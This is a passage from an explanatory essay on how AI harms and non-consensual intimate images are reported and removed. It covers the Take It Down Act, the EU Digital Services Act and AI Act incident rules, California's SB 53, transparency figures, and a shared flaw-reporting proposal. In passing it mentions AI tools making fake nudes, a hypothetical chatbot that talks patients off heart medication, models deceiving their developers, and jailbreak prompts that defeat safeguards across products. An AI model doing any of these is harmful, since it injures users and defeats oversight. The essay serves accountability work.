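*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Li's conclusion that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." This fits X in 2024, but one platform is limited evidence for such a broad claim. Li also warns that a law requiring fast removal could lead platforms to remove other material too.

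### The Take It Down Act's 48 hours

The United States has a law for this kind of image. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The person in the image, or a representative, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that its publication was not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty to remove copies matters because when Li and colleagues tested reporting on X in 2024, X removed only the copy they had reported.

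The Act doesn't require platforms to give reasons, but the FTC has asked them to. In the *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, the FTC's chairman recommends giving each request a number and telling people whether the platform removed the image and, if not, why. The chairman also asks for an easy way for people without an account to submit requests, since the Act protects them too.

Victims can report a platform on a dedicated government site if 48 hours pass without a removal or a reply, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The site also takes complaints about platforms that have no removal process, the FTC (2026) announced when enforcement began. Unlike the general complaints the agency receives about ChatGPT, these concern a specific duty, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $53,088.

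It is less clear which AI products the Act covers. The law applies to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, such as X, and to those that regularly publish or host nonconsensual intimate images. In May, the FTC warned 12 "nudify" services, which use AI to undress people in photographs, under the Act, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). The FTC's *TIDA nudify warning letter template* treats the recipient as a covered platform. A general chatbot that produces a fake nude in a private conversation doesn't fit either description well.

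A court could also decide that the removal duty doesn't cover fakes. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act's criminal provisions mention "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions". The FTC interprets the duty as covering both, but the research service sees arguments on either side.

Even when the law gets an image removed, the model that made it isn't repaired and can produce a slightly different one minutes later. Since the new image isn't an identical copy, the victim has to find it and send another request. Hindi quotes Li's complaint that survivors still have to search for the material, document it, report it and keep watching in case it comes back.

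Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report a fake nude on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that names the Act. Bluesky required people to log in first, and its option was under "Adult content", where a victim might not look. However, this check only covered reporting forms, and X already had a form in 2024. Repeating the original audit would show whether anyone now acts on the reports.

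Prosecution can be more effective than a complaint form against sites whose operators do not intend to act on reports. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) describes a criminal case the Justice Department announced in June against websites accused of publishing AI-generated intimate images. The authorities seized the sites' domain names.

### Do deadlines cause hasty decisions?

Critics of the Act expect platforms to remove lawful material because checking it takes time and refusing a request is risky. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that the law doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal to the person who posted the image, and sets no penalty for bad-faith requests. The law also protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic, and worries that people will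 use it against trans people, sex workers and political speech.

A platform that cared only about money would remove an image whenever the probability that the request is valid exceeds

cost of a wrong removal ÷ (cost of a wrong removal + expected penalty for a wrong refusal)

Suppose a wrong removal costs the platform $20 in lost goodwill. If every wrong refusal drew the maximum penalty, removal would be cheaper than refusal even when only about 1 request in 2,700 was valid. If the FTC penalised 1 wrong refusal in 100, removal would still be cheaper when 1 request in 28 was valid. Platforms have other motives, but the financial incentive heavily favours removal. The law firm ZwillGen also concludes that the Act strongly favours rapid removal, even when a claim is disputed.

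There is little evidence yet of what platforms do under the Act. X's acceptance of 25 doubtful copyright claims supports the critics. By contrast, Facebook may have automatically rejected reports in Myanmar once they reached a deadline. If so, time pressure leads companies to make whichever mistake harms them less, which isn't always removal. A deadline without a penalty may have no effect, as NHTSA's missed investigation targets suggest.

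A legal deadline for one kind of report can also delay other reports. During a surge, a company could meet the 48-hour limit by reading requests about intimate images first, but everyone else would wait longer, including the pharmacist reporting the advice about heart medicine.

Even with these problems, intimate images should not stay online for weeks. A short deadline makes sense when an image is likely to spread quickly and a wrongful removal is easy to undo, but there has to be a way to request that reversal. Copyright law lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice. The Take It Down Act could have included a similar process but did not.

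### Europe's notices, appeals and trusted flaggers

The European Union's Digital Services Act relies more on explanations and appeals than on a fixed deadline. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a hosting service of illegal content. The service must confirm receipt, decide in a timely way, and tell the person what it decided and how to contest it. If it removes a post, Article 17 entitles the author to a statement of reasons.

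Online platforms, meaning hosting services that spread users' content to the public, have further duties. For at least six months after a decision, both the person who reported a post and its author can complain to the platform free of charge. Under Article 20, the platform can't leave the decision on that complaint entirely to software. Either user can then take the dispute to a certified body outside the company, which should normally decide within 90 days. Users pay little or nothing for this, and the body's decision isn't binding.

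Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted reporters a legal status as "trusted flaggers". National regulators appoint them for their expertise, and platforms must give their notices priority. If a flagger submits too many poor notices, the platform can send evidence to the regulator, which can withdraw the status.

These rules fit chatbots badly. The Act defines hosting as storing information a user has provided, which could cover a conversation somebody has shared on a public page. An answer the model writes in a private chat is harder to fit into that definition. The notices also concern illegal content, and bad medical advice is usually legal. Mistral's legalistic reporting form may result from these rules, because the details it requests closely match those listed in Article 16.

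The Act's strictest rules will soon apply to at least part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, the first generative AI service in that tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links could qualify, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had urged the Commission to decide that it could.

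Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains that the DSA threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) stress that the status of ordinary chat, which often involves no search, is still undecided. They see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

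This designation doesn't give ChatGPT's users a right to appeal, because the articles on complaints and dispute bodies apply to online platforms, not search engines. It could still help reveal how OpenAI treats complaints. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the risk assessment to matter for minors and mental well-being, and approved researchers can request data to study such risks. If the designation covers the chat function, a researcher could ask for a sample of complaints about delusions and OpenAI's response to each.

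### Telling governments about serious incidents

European rules for powerful AI models apply to chatbots more directly, but they cover a company's reports to the government rather than its replies to users. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives specific deadlines.

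| Harm in which the model was involved | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company must also report any related pattern from its monitoring, such as a series of near misses, which gives it a reason to group similar complaints.

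The code asks companies to help people report incidents by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". This is weaker than the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), which says the code requires companies to let users and others report incidents "through clear channels". The code also requires companies to look for incidents in police and media reports and on social media. Nothing in this part of the code requires a company to reply to the person who reported an incident or to publish what it told the authorities.

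The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so careless support staff could delay its start. If they answered a European user's report of harm with advice on settings, as they did with Allan Brooks's report, the company might argue that nobody responsible for safety had known about the case. The deadline would work better if it ran from when the company received the message.

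The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should make companies somewhat less afraid of learning about problems, though an injured user could still sue.

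Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, anyone can confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to the state through an online portal, which the state's emergency services office (Cal OES) describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers must generally report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

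Few ordinary complaints would meet the law's definition, which covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen or uncontrolled models, models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe, and catastrophes themselves. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. If a chatbot separately persuaded thousands of patients to stop taking their heart medicine and 60 of them died, the deaths would probably not count as a single incident.

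The form could also be more useful to engineers. The law's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires it to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. The list doesn't mention the model's version or the conversation. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report to the state legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report should at least show whether members of the public use the portal.

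### The figures companies don't publish

Outsiders can't judge most complaint channels because the published figures cover other things. Techdirt includes OpenAI among the companies that issue transparency reports and lists the usual topics: content removals, action against accounts, child abuse material, copyright, spam, scams and government requests. The list has no obvious category for complaints that a model gave dangerous advice.

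Anthropic has published the number of accounts it banned, the number of appeals and the number that succeeded. These figures cover the company's decisions about users, not its model's behaviour, and they don't show how many bans were mistaken. Suppose a company bans 1 million accounts, 50,000 users appeal and 2,000 of them win, a success rate of 4%. The company wrongly banned 2,000 accounts if it made no other mistakes, but 40,000 if it was wrong equally often about users who didn't appeal. Rechecking a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed would narrow that range.

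For complaints about model misbehaviour, the most useful missing figures are how many reports arrive, from how many different people, and about which harms. Outsiders would also need to know how many reports were read by a person, how many were confirmed by staff, how often a second complaint changed the decision, and how many reports led to a change in the model. Waiting times should include the slowest cases, because the median may not reflect them. If software closes 90% of reports in ten minutes and the rest take three weeks, the median is still ten minutes.

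The EU already requires some of this for illegal content. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act makes hosting services publish how many notices they receive, what they did about them and the median time they took to act. Online platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. An AI company could use the same format to report on model misbehaviour without waiting for a new law.

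The Take It Down Act does not require platforms to publish any figures. Techdirt has asked platforms to do so voluntarily, including the share of requests they reject, the average time to removal and the number of images they later restore. The number of restored images would be good evidence about hasty removal, but only for platforms that let people appeal. A platform with no appeals could report zero restorations even if it had removed many images by mistake.

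### One report for several companies

A prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards may also work on competing chatbots and on products built on the same model, possibly by hundreds of other companies. To alert them all, whoever finds the prompt has to track down each company's reporting form.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a shared system for reporting flaws in AI models. It is modelled on software security, where researchers have long-established ways to report vulnerabilities. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. AI companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to punish people who looked for them in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

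Such a system could also reveal patterns that no single company can see. Suppose five companies each get an average of one complaint a day about dangerous medical advice. Then a false claim about a drug spreads online, the companies' models repeat it, and each company gets three complaints in one day. Each would get three or more by chance on about 1 day in 12, so none of them would investigate. But together they have 15 complaints when 5 would be normal, and a total that high would occur by chance on only about 1 day in 4,400.

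Longpre and colleagues have built part of the proposal, a reporting form called FLARE-AI. The form is probably the easiest part, since people can use it before any company agrees to anything. Sharing reports requires companies to accept them from an outside body, and protecting researchers requires companies to give up some legal options. Google's bug bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, is narrower than what Longpre and colleagues want.

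A shared desk would attract machine-written reports, as curl did, and would need people to sort them. It would also hold working jailbreaks, so it should send details only to the affected companies until they have had time to fix the flaws. The public routes in Europe and California could one day pass reports to such a desk, but for now they accept only the most serious harms.
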